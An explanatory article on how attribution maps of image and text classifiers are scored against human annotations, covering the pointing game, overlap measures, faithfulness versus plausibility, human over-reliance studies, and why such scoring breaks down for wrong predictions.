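# Human-annotated ground truth for judging model explanations, and why it fails when the model is wrong

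## How are explanations scored against human annotations?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "zebra" or "elephant", or messages into "medicine" or "electronics". Most current classifiers are neural networks. They hold millions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers does not reveal why a particular photograph was classified as a zebra. Attribution methods try to explain this by taking a trained classifier and a single input, and giving every pixel or word a score that estimates how much it contributed to the classifier's output for one class, called the target class. Together, the scores make up an attribution map (or saliency map), which is usually shown as a heatmap over the input. A classifier computes an output for every class, so the same photograph has different maps for "zebra" and "elephant", and the person running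 the method has to choose the target class.

A map can be wrong about the classifier, so researchers often check it against a human annotation, which is a box, an outline or a list of words that people marked as showing the labelled class. The comparison takes little extra work because several large image collections already come with boxes, but it fails when the classifier's prediction is wrong.

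*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. With "elephant" as the target class, the map from the plain version of the method also highlighted the zebra, while a refined version picked out the elephant more cleanly. The human annotation for a picture like this is a box or outline around each animal, labeled with its name.

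Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give an example from text classification. The target class was an internet discussion group on electronics, and a human annotator marked the words relevant to that topic in a message titled "Can Radio Freq. Be Used To Measure Distance?". The attribution map gave weight to the sender's surname, Kolstad, which the annotator had not marked. Poerner and colleagues found that 11 of the name's 13 appearances in the whole collection of messages were in electronics posts, so the network had probably learned to use it as a clue.

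That word list came from Mohseni and Ragan's *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018). They recruited two electrical engineers and two physicians to highlight words in 100 documents on each of two topics, asking them to mark the words a reader would need to recognise the topic. They also had ten people use a stylus to circle the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs. A box in an ordinary object-detection dataset only marks where the object is. In both cases the annotator works from the input and its label and knows nothing about the classifier.

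Attribution methods fall mostly into three families. Gradient methods compute how much the class score would change if each pixel or word changed slightly. Propagation methods pass the class score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units that produced it. Perturbation methods hide or blur parts of the input and measure how much the class score changes.

### The pointing game

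Zhang and colleagues devised the best-known comparison, the pointing game. For each image they took a class that the dataset's own labels list as present, and computed the map with that class as the target. They then found the single highest-scoring point of the map. If the point lay on any annotated instance of the class, or within 15 pixels of one, they counted a hit, and otherwise a miss. A photograph with a sheep and a dog in it therefore gives two trials, one for each animal. The accuracy for each class is

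accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the mean of these accuracies over all classes, so a rare class weighs as much as a common one. The 15-pixel margin was a concession to one of the competing methods, whose maps measured only 7 pixels along their shorter side and so could not point precisely.

The cue is always a true label, so a photograph in which the classifier failed to recognise the sheep is still scored on its "sheep" map. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the game "does not account for the CNN model's classification accuracy" (a CNN, or convolutional neural network, was the usual type of image classifier at the time). It compares the "spatial selectiveness" of the maps. The researchers were mainly interested in localisation, which means getting a network trained only on image-level labels to show where in a picture an object is. A true label and a human box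 are the right reference for that purpose.

They ran the game on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC07, scored against boxes, and on 40,137 validation images of COCO, a collection with 80 object categories and often several objects per picture, scored against outlines. Since the game is trivial when one large object fills the frame, they also reported a "difficult" subset, in which the target class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. As a baseline they used a rule that ignores both the network and the picture and always points at the image centre. These are the mean accuracies, in per cent, for maps of GoogleNet, the strongest of the three networks they tried:

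| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
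| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Excitation Backprop is their own propagation method. Its contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which removes what both maps share.

The centre baseline in the first row, which has no access to the classifier, gets 69.5% on VOC07 because many objects in that collection are large or near the middle. The best method beats it by 15.6 points there and by almost 30 points on the difficult subset, so the harder images distinguish methods more clearly. With CNN-S, an older network, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on VOC07, below the centre baseline. A pointing-game score is hard to interpret without this baseline, and later papers do not always include it. *Abs-CAM* (2022), for example, ranks seven methods on 300 images, with scores between 0.576 and 0.652, but its table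 has no centre baseline.

Zhang and colleagues also show a picture in which the network's attention map for a sink highlights the faucet, because faucets and sinks so often appear together, and they list it as a typical failure. The map does fail someone who wants to find sinks, but if the network recognises sinks by their faucets, it correctly shows what the network relies on.

### From localisation to a general test

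Within three years the pointing game had become a standard way of ranking explanation methods. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, called scoring maps against annotations of image content "a common approach" and made the game easy for others to run by rebuilding it in TorchRay, a public software library. In their results, a method's score also depended on the network being explained. On VOC07, contrastive Excitation Backprop ranked fourth on the VGG16 network, at 79.9%, and first on ResNet50, at 90.7%. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that a method can do only as well in the game as the classifier allows, so it advises against making the game the main criterion for a good method, though it still uses the game to compare settings.

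Poerner and colleagues had by then carried the game over to text. An explanation scores a hit if its highest-scoring word is on the human word list:

hit = 1 if the top word of the map is in the annotator's list, and 0 otherwise

On the Mohseni and Ragan documents, a word picked at random scored between 6% and 9%, depending on the network. The strongest method overall, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on short snippets of the document, scored between 76% and 85%. The scores exclude documents that the network misclassified, which made up 20% to 27% of the total.

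This last step departs from the original rules, and it has become common. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) applies the game to 300 correctly classified photographs from each dataset, on the stated assumption that a map explaining a predicted label should highlight a region that overlaps the human box for that label. *SUNY* (2023) also keeps only correctly predicted images, and a survey, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), includes the restriction in its definition of a hit as a point inside the box of the "correctly predicted category". The game therefore has at least two forms. The original uses the true label as the target, whatever the classifier predicted. In the restricted form, the experimenter removes every case where the true and predicted labels differ, so the target is both.

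Other changes address the fact that one point is very little evidence. A map could scatter its scores over the whole picture and still win, provided that its peak landed in the box. According to *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), Gu and colleagues found the original too forgiving and extended it to every point above a threshold, so that each high-scoring pixel outside the box counts as a miss. The energy-based pointing game does away with the threshold and asks what share of the map's total score lies in the box:

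energy share = (sum of map scores inside the box) / (sum of all map scores)

### Overlap measures

The energy share already comes close to a second group of measures, which compare regions instead of points. Call the set of annotated pixels or words G, and the set that the map highlights S. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, define three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

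- intersection over union (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- share of the annotation covered = |G ∩ S| / |G|
- share of the map inside the annotation = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Here |G| is the number of elements in G, G ∩ S is the set of elements in both G and S, and G ∪ S is the set of elements in either. In machine learning, the second score is called recall and the third is called precision.

Suppose a photograph is divided into 100 cells. The annotator's box around a sheep takes up 40 cells, the map highlights 30, and 24 cells are in both. The union is 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 cells, so IoU is 24/46, or about 0.52. The map covers 24/40 = 0.60 of the box, and 24/30 = 0.80 of the map lies inside the box. A second map highlights only the 10 cells of the sheep's face. All of this map lies inside the box, so the last measure rises to 1, but coverage and IoU both fall to 0.25. If the classifier recognises sheep by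 their faces, the second map is the better explanation, yet it scores badly on IoU while being certain to score a hit in the pointing game.

Most methods give every pixel a number, so researchers have to choose how high a number must be for the pixel to count as part of S. For gradient maps, Boggust and colleagues kept the pixels more than one standard deviation above the map's mean. For LIME, a method that hides patches of the image and fits a simple linear model to the results, they kept the five patches that most supported the prediction. Lowering the cutoff never reduces coverage, but it usually puts more of S outside the box.

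In text, the units are words or word fragments, and the annotation is called a rationale, meaning the words an annotator marks to justify a label. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of such datasets, uses IoU between marked spans, along with precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. For methods that give graded scores, it measures the area under the precision-recall curve across all thresholds, which avoids picking one cut-off. *ERASER* also warns that most of its rationales are enough to justify the label but do not contain all the evidence. A map that finds other good evidence in the same document will therefore score lower.

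Mohseni and Ragan used precision and recall to score LIME maps of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on their 100 photographs. Precision was 0.39 and recall was 0.58. They took the low precision as a sign that LIME was highlighting irrelevant regions, and pointed to a cat picture in which two of the highlighted patches were not on the cat. Those patches are irrelevant to a person looking for a cat, but they may have mattered to Inception v3, and the ten human annotators had no information about whether they did.

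### Faithfulness and plausibility

Research on explanations describes this difference with the terms plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, established how the terms are now used. They took the definitions from earlier work, including Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, who had separated "descriptive" from "persuasive" explanations. They objected that many papers conflated plausibility and faithfulness, or never said which one they were measuring.

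They illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will get better at spotting errors, since the explanations look sensible for correct answers and silly for wrong ones. Yet the highlights are random and don't reflect the classifier's reasons. The same paper gives a more realistic case, in which a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome.

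Comparing explanations with human annotations measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, because such labels bring in people's prior views of what the model ought to do. Many later papers also separate the two kinds of measure. *REFER* (2023) reports overlap with human rationales as plausibility, and tests faithfulness by checking how the output depends on the highlighted words. *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) puts the pointing game, IoU, precision, recall and F1 under "alignment", separate from faithfulness. Its example is a set of lung scans in which every image with a nodule happens to carry a watermark. A classifier may learn to rely on the watermark, and a map that highlights it is then faithful but misaligned.

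Overlap is only a proxy for plausibility, because nobody asks the annotators whether the map convinces them. *HIVE* (2021) did show explanations to people, and participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

Faithfulness is harder to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would be perfectly faithful, since it has to simplify the model, and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their definitions and that view. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

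## Why do explanations of wrong predictions matter?

A classifier's wrong answer does not show whether the fault lies in the network, the training data, or the test image's label. Each fault needs a different repair, so engineers want explanations that help them find the cause and fix the model or the data. A doctor has to decide whether to overrule a computer's diagnosis, and a person whom a system has misjudged may want to contest the decision. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) mentions vision systems that pick out a suspected shoplifter or a suspected participant in the US Capitol riot. Someone wrongly accused by such a system has a stronger case if they can show that it relied on something irrelevant.

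These uses all require a faithful explanation, because a map that shows sensible evidence for a badly made decision hides the fault. Sometimes the faithful explanation is reassuring. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, applied it to a photograph of an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network had classified the guitar as electric, giving that class a probability of 32%, against 24% for acoustic. LIME traced the answer to the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that this should increase trust in the network, since the mistake was reasonable.

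They also tested whether explanations help people repair a classifier, using one trained to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It got 94.0% right on held-out messages from the same collection, but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. The messages contained clues that do not carry over to other texts, such as headers and authors' names, like the surname Kolstad in the electronics messages. Ten online workers with no training in machine learning each read LIME explanations for ten messages and marked the words they thought should not count. For each worker, the researchers retrained the classifier without the words that worker had marked. They gave each new version to five more workers, then repeated the step. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although no worker had seen those pages. Each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work.

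### The husky and the wolf

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features that Inception computed from the pictures. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow was a spurious feature, meaning that it correlated with the label in the training data but does not make an animal a wolf.

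The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the two errors, the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

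After the 27 students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow rose from 12 to 25. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without explanations. People may think harder when they hear a question again, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase in mentions of snow. However, the students were judging a whole classifier, with one very visible flaw, from a set of examples that included both kinds of error. Explanations have helped much less with the different task of deciding whether a single prediction is wrong.

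### Sorting errors by overlap

Looking through explanations one at a time is slow, and it is easy to pick only the striking ones. Boggust and colleagues designed Shared Interest to sort thousands of them at once. It combines the three overlap measures with whether the prediction was correct, which gives eight patterns:

| Overlap of map and annotation | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
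| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Map mostly inside the annotation, but covering little of it | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |
| Map covering most of the annotation, but spreading well outside it | Context dependent | Context confusion |

The image examples come from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. LIME maps show which parts of the image supported the predicted class, while the human box marks the object named by the label. The text examples come from a network that reads beer reviews and predicts the reviewer's rating of the aroma, from 0 to 1. Their annotations mark the sentences about aroma.

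A confuser is an error in which the map and the annotation match closely. In the image example, the label is "moped" and the network predicted "motor scooter". The network relied on the right object, and the two names are so close that the label is ambiguous. In the text example, the network used almost all the annotated words, which are positive, and predicted a strongly positive rating for aroma, but the reviewer had given it only 0.6.

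In the insufficient subset example, two whippets sit in a shopping cart. The label is "shopping cart", but the network predicted "whippet", and the map highlights the dogs' faces. Because the dogs are in the cart, the map lies largely inside the cart's box even though the network was not using the cart. The beer network made the same type of error when it predicted a rating of 0.3 from the words "vague" and "odor". The true rating was 0.6, and the same passage praised "caramel malt" and "noble hops".

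A distractor is an error in which the map falls mostly outside the annotation. In one photograph labelled "moped", the network predicted "church" from the pixels showing a church in the background. In a beer review that called the aroma sweet and malty, the network predicted a negative aroma rating from the words "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" elsewhere in the text.

In context confusion, the network uses the labelled object but is misled by something around it. In one image, a trailer truck stands beside a field, the map covers both, and the network predicted "harvester". For one beer, the network also used words such as "impressive" and "extremely" from the sentences around the aroma passage, and predicted 0.9 instead of 0.6.

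Three of these four photographs are poor evidence against the network. A moped and a motor scooter are nearly the same thing, and the whippets and the church are in the pictures, but ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. Only the harvester looks like a plain mistake. An engineer who retrained the network not to recognize the church would be fixing the wrong thing. Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem in their own study when they re-examined the medium-difficulty ImageNet photographs that one group of participants had misjudged. About 63% of them had debatable labels.

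Human annotations can be faulty too. Boggust and colleagues showed the sorted beer reviews to a researcher who had worked with the same reviews before. In the sufficient context group, where the prediction is right but the map misses the annotation, the researcher noticed for the first time that some annotations were incomplete or incorrect.

The patterns are only as reliable as the maps they are based on, as Boggust and colleagues acknowledge. If LIME's map of the trailer truck is inaccurate, the field may not have contributed to the error. The sorting is therefore best used to find cases to investigate.

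They also tried it with a dermatologist, using a network they had trained to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. It reached 82.2% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. The annotations were outlines of the lesions. Of the cases where the network had correctly recognised a cancer from the lesion itself, the dermatologist said "obviously it does a pretty good job". The dermatologist did not object to maps that included the surrounding skin, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge and the network might be detecting subtle changes there. But the sufficient context and distractor groups contained many images in which the network had relied on skin far from the lesion or on artifacts in the picture. Some of these artifacts appeared only in the dataset's benign images, so the network could use them as a shortcut that would fail in a clinic.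 After seeing how many such images there were, the dermatologist said "I would discard the model."

This evidence comes from one 30-minute session with one dermatologist. The researchers showed examples of each pattern, and the dermatologist suggested what to look into next. Nobody compared the result with what the same person would have concluded from unsorted heatmaps. Still, the session suggests that sorted explanations can expose a flaw that a good accuracy figure hides. The verdict also depended on medical knowledge, because the annotation alone was not enough to tell informative skin from a misleading artifact.

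### Do high-scoring maps help people catch errors?

Nguyen and colleagues tested this directly with 320 members of the public and 11 machine-learning researchers. Each participant saw a photograph, a network's predicted label and its confidence in that label, then answered yes or no to whether the label was correct. Half of the public group worked on ImageNet and half on Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds that most people cannot tell apart. After practice and attention checks, each person answered 30 questions. A third of the images were photographs that the network had classified correctly, and a third were unaltered photographs that it had misclassified. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the network fail.

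The study divided participants into five groups. One saw only the confidence score. Two groups also saw attribution maps for the predicted label, either from Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces a coarse heatmap, or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that most raises the class score. A fourth group saw heatmaps from a salient-object detector, which highlights the most prominent object in a picture without access to the classifier. The last group saw three nearest neighbours, the training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the input. The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that were correct. The "all" columns include adversarial images, and the others cover ordinary photographs only.

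| What people saw besides the confidence score | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, right predictions | ImageNet, wrong predictions | Dogs, all | Dogs, right predictions | Dogs, wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.44 | 85.62 | 60.80 | 61.71 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 89.14 | 59.38 | 60.56 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 86.67 | 60.31 | 56.67 | 79.03 | 32.48 |
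| Salient-object detector | 72.06 | 83.77 | 60.42 | 61.67 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 89.28 | 63.33 | 57.20 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

Neither attribution method helped people recognise wrong predictions. On ImageNet the differences were small. On Dogs, where random guessing would catch 50% of the errors, people with Extremal Perturbation maps caught 32%, about nine points fewer than people with no explanation. They also accepted more of the labels, 73% against 67%. People with the salient-object detector did best on wrong dog labels, but they did so by rejecting more labels, right or wrong, which also gave them the lowest score on correct predictions. Accuracy on errors should be considered alongside accuracy on correct predictions, because a person who rejects every label will catch every error.

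The study contained far more errors than the network makes in ordinary use, so Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results to match realistic proportions. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence made the right decision 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. Heatmaps can therefore make a human-AI team more accurate overall. In the Grad-CAM group, the benefit came mainly from accepting correct labels. People using Extremal Perturbation heatmaps caught 86% of the wrong ImageNet labels that had under 30% confidence, compared with 79% for people without a heatmap. But when the network was wrong with at least 80% confidence, they caught 37% of the errors on ImageNet, compared with 43% without a heatmap, and only 15% on Dogs, compared with 26%.

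Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the usual scores predict any of this. They computed pointing-game, IoU and localisation scores for the maps of 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset, then correlated each score with how often people had judged the photograph correctly. The localisation score counts a map as correct if a box around its highlighted area overlaps the human box with an IoU above 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 would mean no linear relation. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for IoU and 0.15 for localisation. For Grad-CAM on Dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

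Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of explanation. Noise from so few judgments pushes correlations towards zero, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger. The test also left out every misclassified photograph, because the human boxes mark the true class. It shows that the scores are a poor guide to how useful a map is when the network is right, but it did not measure this for wrong predictions.

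Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, included wrong predictions but no human judges. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital and tested each on 303,768 decisions there and at sites in the USA and Vietnam. For each decision, they measured how strongly the saliency map concentrated on a relevant region of the chest, and tested whether this helped an automatic detector separate wrong predictions from right ones. Adding this measure to the network's confidence improved the detector's area under the curve, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by at most 0.011. For one of the networks, the relation between concentration and correctness reversed from one hospital to another.

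A likely reason is that many maps look similar whether the prediction is right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the heatmaps often just highlighted the main object in either case. On dogs, they tended to cover a broad area of the body without picking out the features that distinguish breeds. Such a map can score well against a box around the dog, but it gives the viewer no reason to doubt the predicted breed.

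### Convincing explanations and over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance in the usual way, as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Recent studies mostly agree that explanations protect only weakly against over-reliance, but differ on whether they make it worse.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), in which 63 students checked answers that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, had written to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw highlights linking statements in the answer to facts in the question, and the others saw the same text without highlights. With highlights, students recognised right answers more often (84.48% against 78.82%) and took about 15 seconds less per answer,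 but they recognised wrong answers much less often (54.83% against 72.21%). On these figures, highlights improve a reader's overall accuracy only when fewer than about one answer in four is wrong, and even then the reader misses more of the errors. The highlights present supporting evidence in a similar way to attribution maps, but they are not attribution maps, because the language models wrote them.

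Evidence from medicine is similar but weaker. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers and students. Participants gave a diagnosis, then saw the AI's heatmap, and finally its diagnosis with a confidence figure. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap and 57.5% after the AI's diagnosis, though the researchers did not report the drop as statistically significant. When the AI was right, accuracy stayed at 49.2% after the heatmap and rose to 62.6% after the AI's diagnosis. Each person saw only three examinations, many of them on a phone, and the AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations in the pool.

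*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, found that clinicians generally rated heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy. Its more rigorous studies were less favourable. In one, seeing an AI's prediction raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a saliency map raised it to only 88.5%. Of the decisions they changed because of an explanation, 31% changed for the worse. *EPIC* (2025), which explains image classifications by showing typical examples, reports that its users also had trouble recognising wrong predictions.

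People also over-rely on AI that gives no explanation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61.0% of participants who saw a model's suggested answers adopted one when the model was wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues against explanations by citing a finding that a biased AI with explanations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 9.1 percentage points, but that figure combines the effect of the bad advice with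 the effect of the explanations. It shows that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians from the bad advice, but not that they lowered accuracy further.

Some results are more encouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions together with AI systems, explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice that an AI was unreliable. In the same experiment, misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than errors in text did, which is a concern for heatmaps in particular.

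An argument by Fok and Weld (2024) could reconcile these findings. As *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises it, explanations rarely make a person and an AI better together than either is alone, because they do not help the person verify the answer. The nearest neighbours in the study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen fit this account. When the network mistook a bee eater for a lorikeet, the neighbours were real lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph plainly lacked. With dogs, the neighbours often came from a breed that looked almost identical to the correct one, and people who could not tell the two apart tended to accept the wrong label.

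## Why can the pointing game not score explanations of wrong predictions?

When a classifier makes a mistake, an attribution map can target only one of the true and predicted classes. The predicted class is the decision that needs explaining, but the human annotation is for the true class.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes a tiger shark that the image classifier ResNet-18 mistook for a hammerhead. The Grad-CAM map for "hammerhead" highlighted the animal's tail, while the maps for correctly classified sharks covered the whole body. Cai suggests that a viewer would doubt the prediction and might infer that the network went wrong because this tail resembles a hammerhead's. Cai did not test that inference, for example by hiding the tail, but an engineer wants this kind of clue from an explanation of an error.

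Suppose the dataset has a human-drawn box around this tiger shark. For the pointing game, an experimenter can use either "tiger shark" or "hammerhead" as the target, or leave the photograph out.

### If the true label is the target

Under the original rules, the pointing game is scored on the map for "tiger shark", the correct class. This map shows which parts of the picture supported that class, but not why the network predicted "hammerhead". If the map peaks on the animal's head, it counts as a hit, and the tail does not affect the score.

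The network may also have found almost no support for the true class, but the map still has a highest point, and the game will use it. *Ablation Path Saliency* describes a method that gradually replaces a picture with a neutral one, such as a blurred copy, in an order that keeps the target class's probability high for as long as possible. One way to turn this sequence into a single map is to take the smallest remaining piece of the picture for which the target class still ranks first. If the network has predicted another class, there may be no such piece. The method then uses the stage where the target class's probability is highest, so that the pointing game always has something to score. The paper adds that in critical applications it would probably be better to discard such cases and use a different method.

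The experimenter also has to decide which number the map should explain. A network first computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Grad-CAM usually explains the raw score. Cai proves that if it explains the probability instead, the map for class c, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, is

probability map(c) = p(c) × Σ p(k) × [raw map(c) − raw map(k)]

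where p(k) is the probability of class k and the sum runs over all classes other than c. Suppose the network gives "hammerhead" a probability of 90% and "tiger shark" 5%. In the sum for "tiger shark", the difference from the hammerhead map has a weight of 0.90, and the differences from all other classes share a weight of 0.05. The result mainly shows where the support for "tiger shark" exceeds the support for "hammerhead". A body part that supports both equally will nearly cancel out, although it would show up in the raw map. Two experimenters could therefore use the same method and the same target on this photograph and get a hit and a miss, with both maps accurate about the number they explain.

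Cai objects to true-label targets mainly because they make the model's accuracy a confounder, which affects the score even though the score isn't meant to measure it. An accurate classifier usually has strong evidence for the true class, so maps for that class have something to highlight. The same explanation method may score worse on a weaker classifier without being any less faithful. Cai accepts true-label targets when a well-trained network is consistently right and the aim is to see whether a method finds the corresponding evidence. In the paper's experiments, Cai used the predicted label, partly because it is often the only label users have, and left out IoU and other localisation measures.

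### If the predicted label is the target

A map for "hammerhead" explains the decision the network made. But the photograph contains no hammerhead, so the dataset has no box for the map to overlap.

The experimenter could compare the hammerhead map with the tiger shark's box, which would produce a hit because the tail is part of the tiger shark. But the same rule would produce a miss for Boggust and colleagues' moped photograph, where the map highlighted the church, a sensible explanation for the answer "church". The comparison helps sort errors but does not measure the map's quality.

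New annotations would not help much. Annotators could mark whatever in the picture looks most like a hammerhead, but they would be guessing why the network predicted that class, and a map that differed from their marks might be more accurate.

*Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, tried to extend the pointing game to classes that are absent from the image. The original rules test only maps for classes that are present, so they do not penalise a map for "bird" that highlights a zebra in a picture without birds. The revised game tests maps for the five classes that the network ranks highest for each image, whether or not they are present. If the highest value of a map falls below a chosen threshold, the map counts as rejecting that class. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% under these rules, against 60.30% for contrastive Excitation Backprop.

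The revised rules reward a method for producing faint maps of absent classes, which makes sense for finding objects. But if a network ranks "bird" highly because of the zebra's stripes, a faithful map for "bird" should highlight the zebra strongly, and this would count as a failure under the revised rules. The problem is worst when the absent class is the network's top prediction, since the network then has more support for that class than for any other.

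### If the errors are left out

Many researchers avoid the choice by discarding every input that the classifier got wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, repeats a recommendation by Fan and colleagues (2022) to use only samples that the model predicts correctly and with sufficient confidence. The aim is to separate the quality of the explanation from the accuracy of the model.

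Testing explanations only on correct predictions can remove the cases that the question is about. A shorter paper on Grad-CAM, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), asked people to compare maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less reliable AlexNet, and judge which network was more reliable. It used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so that people would judge the maps and not the answers. People could tell the networks apart better with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of the method, than with an older technique. However, they judged reliability without seeing any of the errors that make one network less reliable than the other.

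Poerner and colleagues had 188 hand-annotated newsgroup messages. For each of five networks, they discarded the 20% to 27% that the network had misclassified, which left between 137 and 150. For the network with the most errors, the explanations of 51 wrong predictions went untested. Each network was also tested on a different set of messages, so scores are not strictly comparable between networks, although comparing explanation methods on any one network is still fair. Poerner and colleagues used this benchmark only for reference.

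Discarding the misclassified documents biases the sample toward cases where human and network agree, because a network is more likely to be right when it relies on words that indicate the topic. A method that always produces sensible-looking maps will do well on this sample but may fail to show the bad reasons behind an error. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human labels in tests of faithfulness partly because it should be possible to interpret incorrect predictions just as well as correct ones.

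Another experiment by Poerner and colleagues suggests that the omission can matter a great deal. Their networks read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. A map scored a hit if its highest-scoring word was a noun of the predicted number. This rule needs no human annotation and also works for wrong predictions. On one network's correct predictions, a form of integrated gradients, which averages gradients over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one, scored 73%, and LIMSSE, the researchers' own method based on short snippets, scored 75%. On wrong predictions, the two methods scored 19% and 52%. Choosing a word at random would have scored 33% on the correct predictions and 12% on the wrong ones.

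A test limited to correct predictions would have rated these two methods as equal. But the figures don't show that LIMSSE is more faithful when the prediction is wrong. In one sentence that Poerner and colleagues show, LIMSSE highlighted any singular noun, whatever its role, and a method that does this would score hits under this rule. The networks may also have used clues other than nouns, such as "few" before a plural verb, in which case a faithful map would count as a miss.

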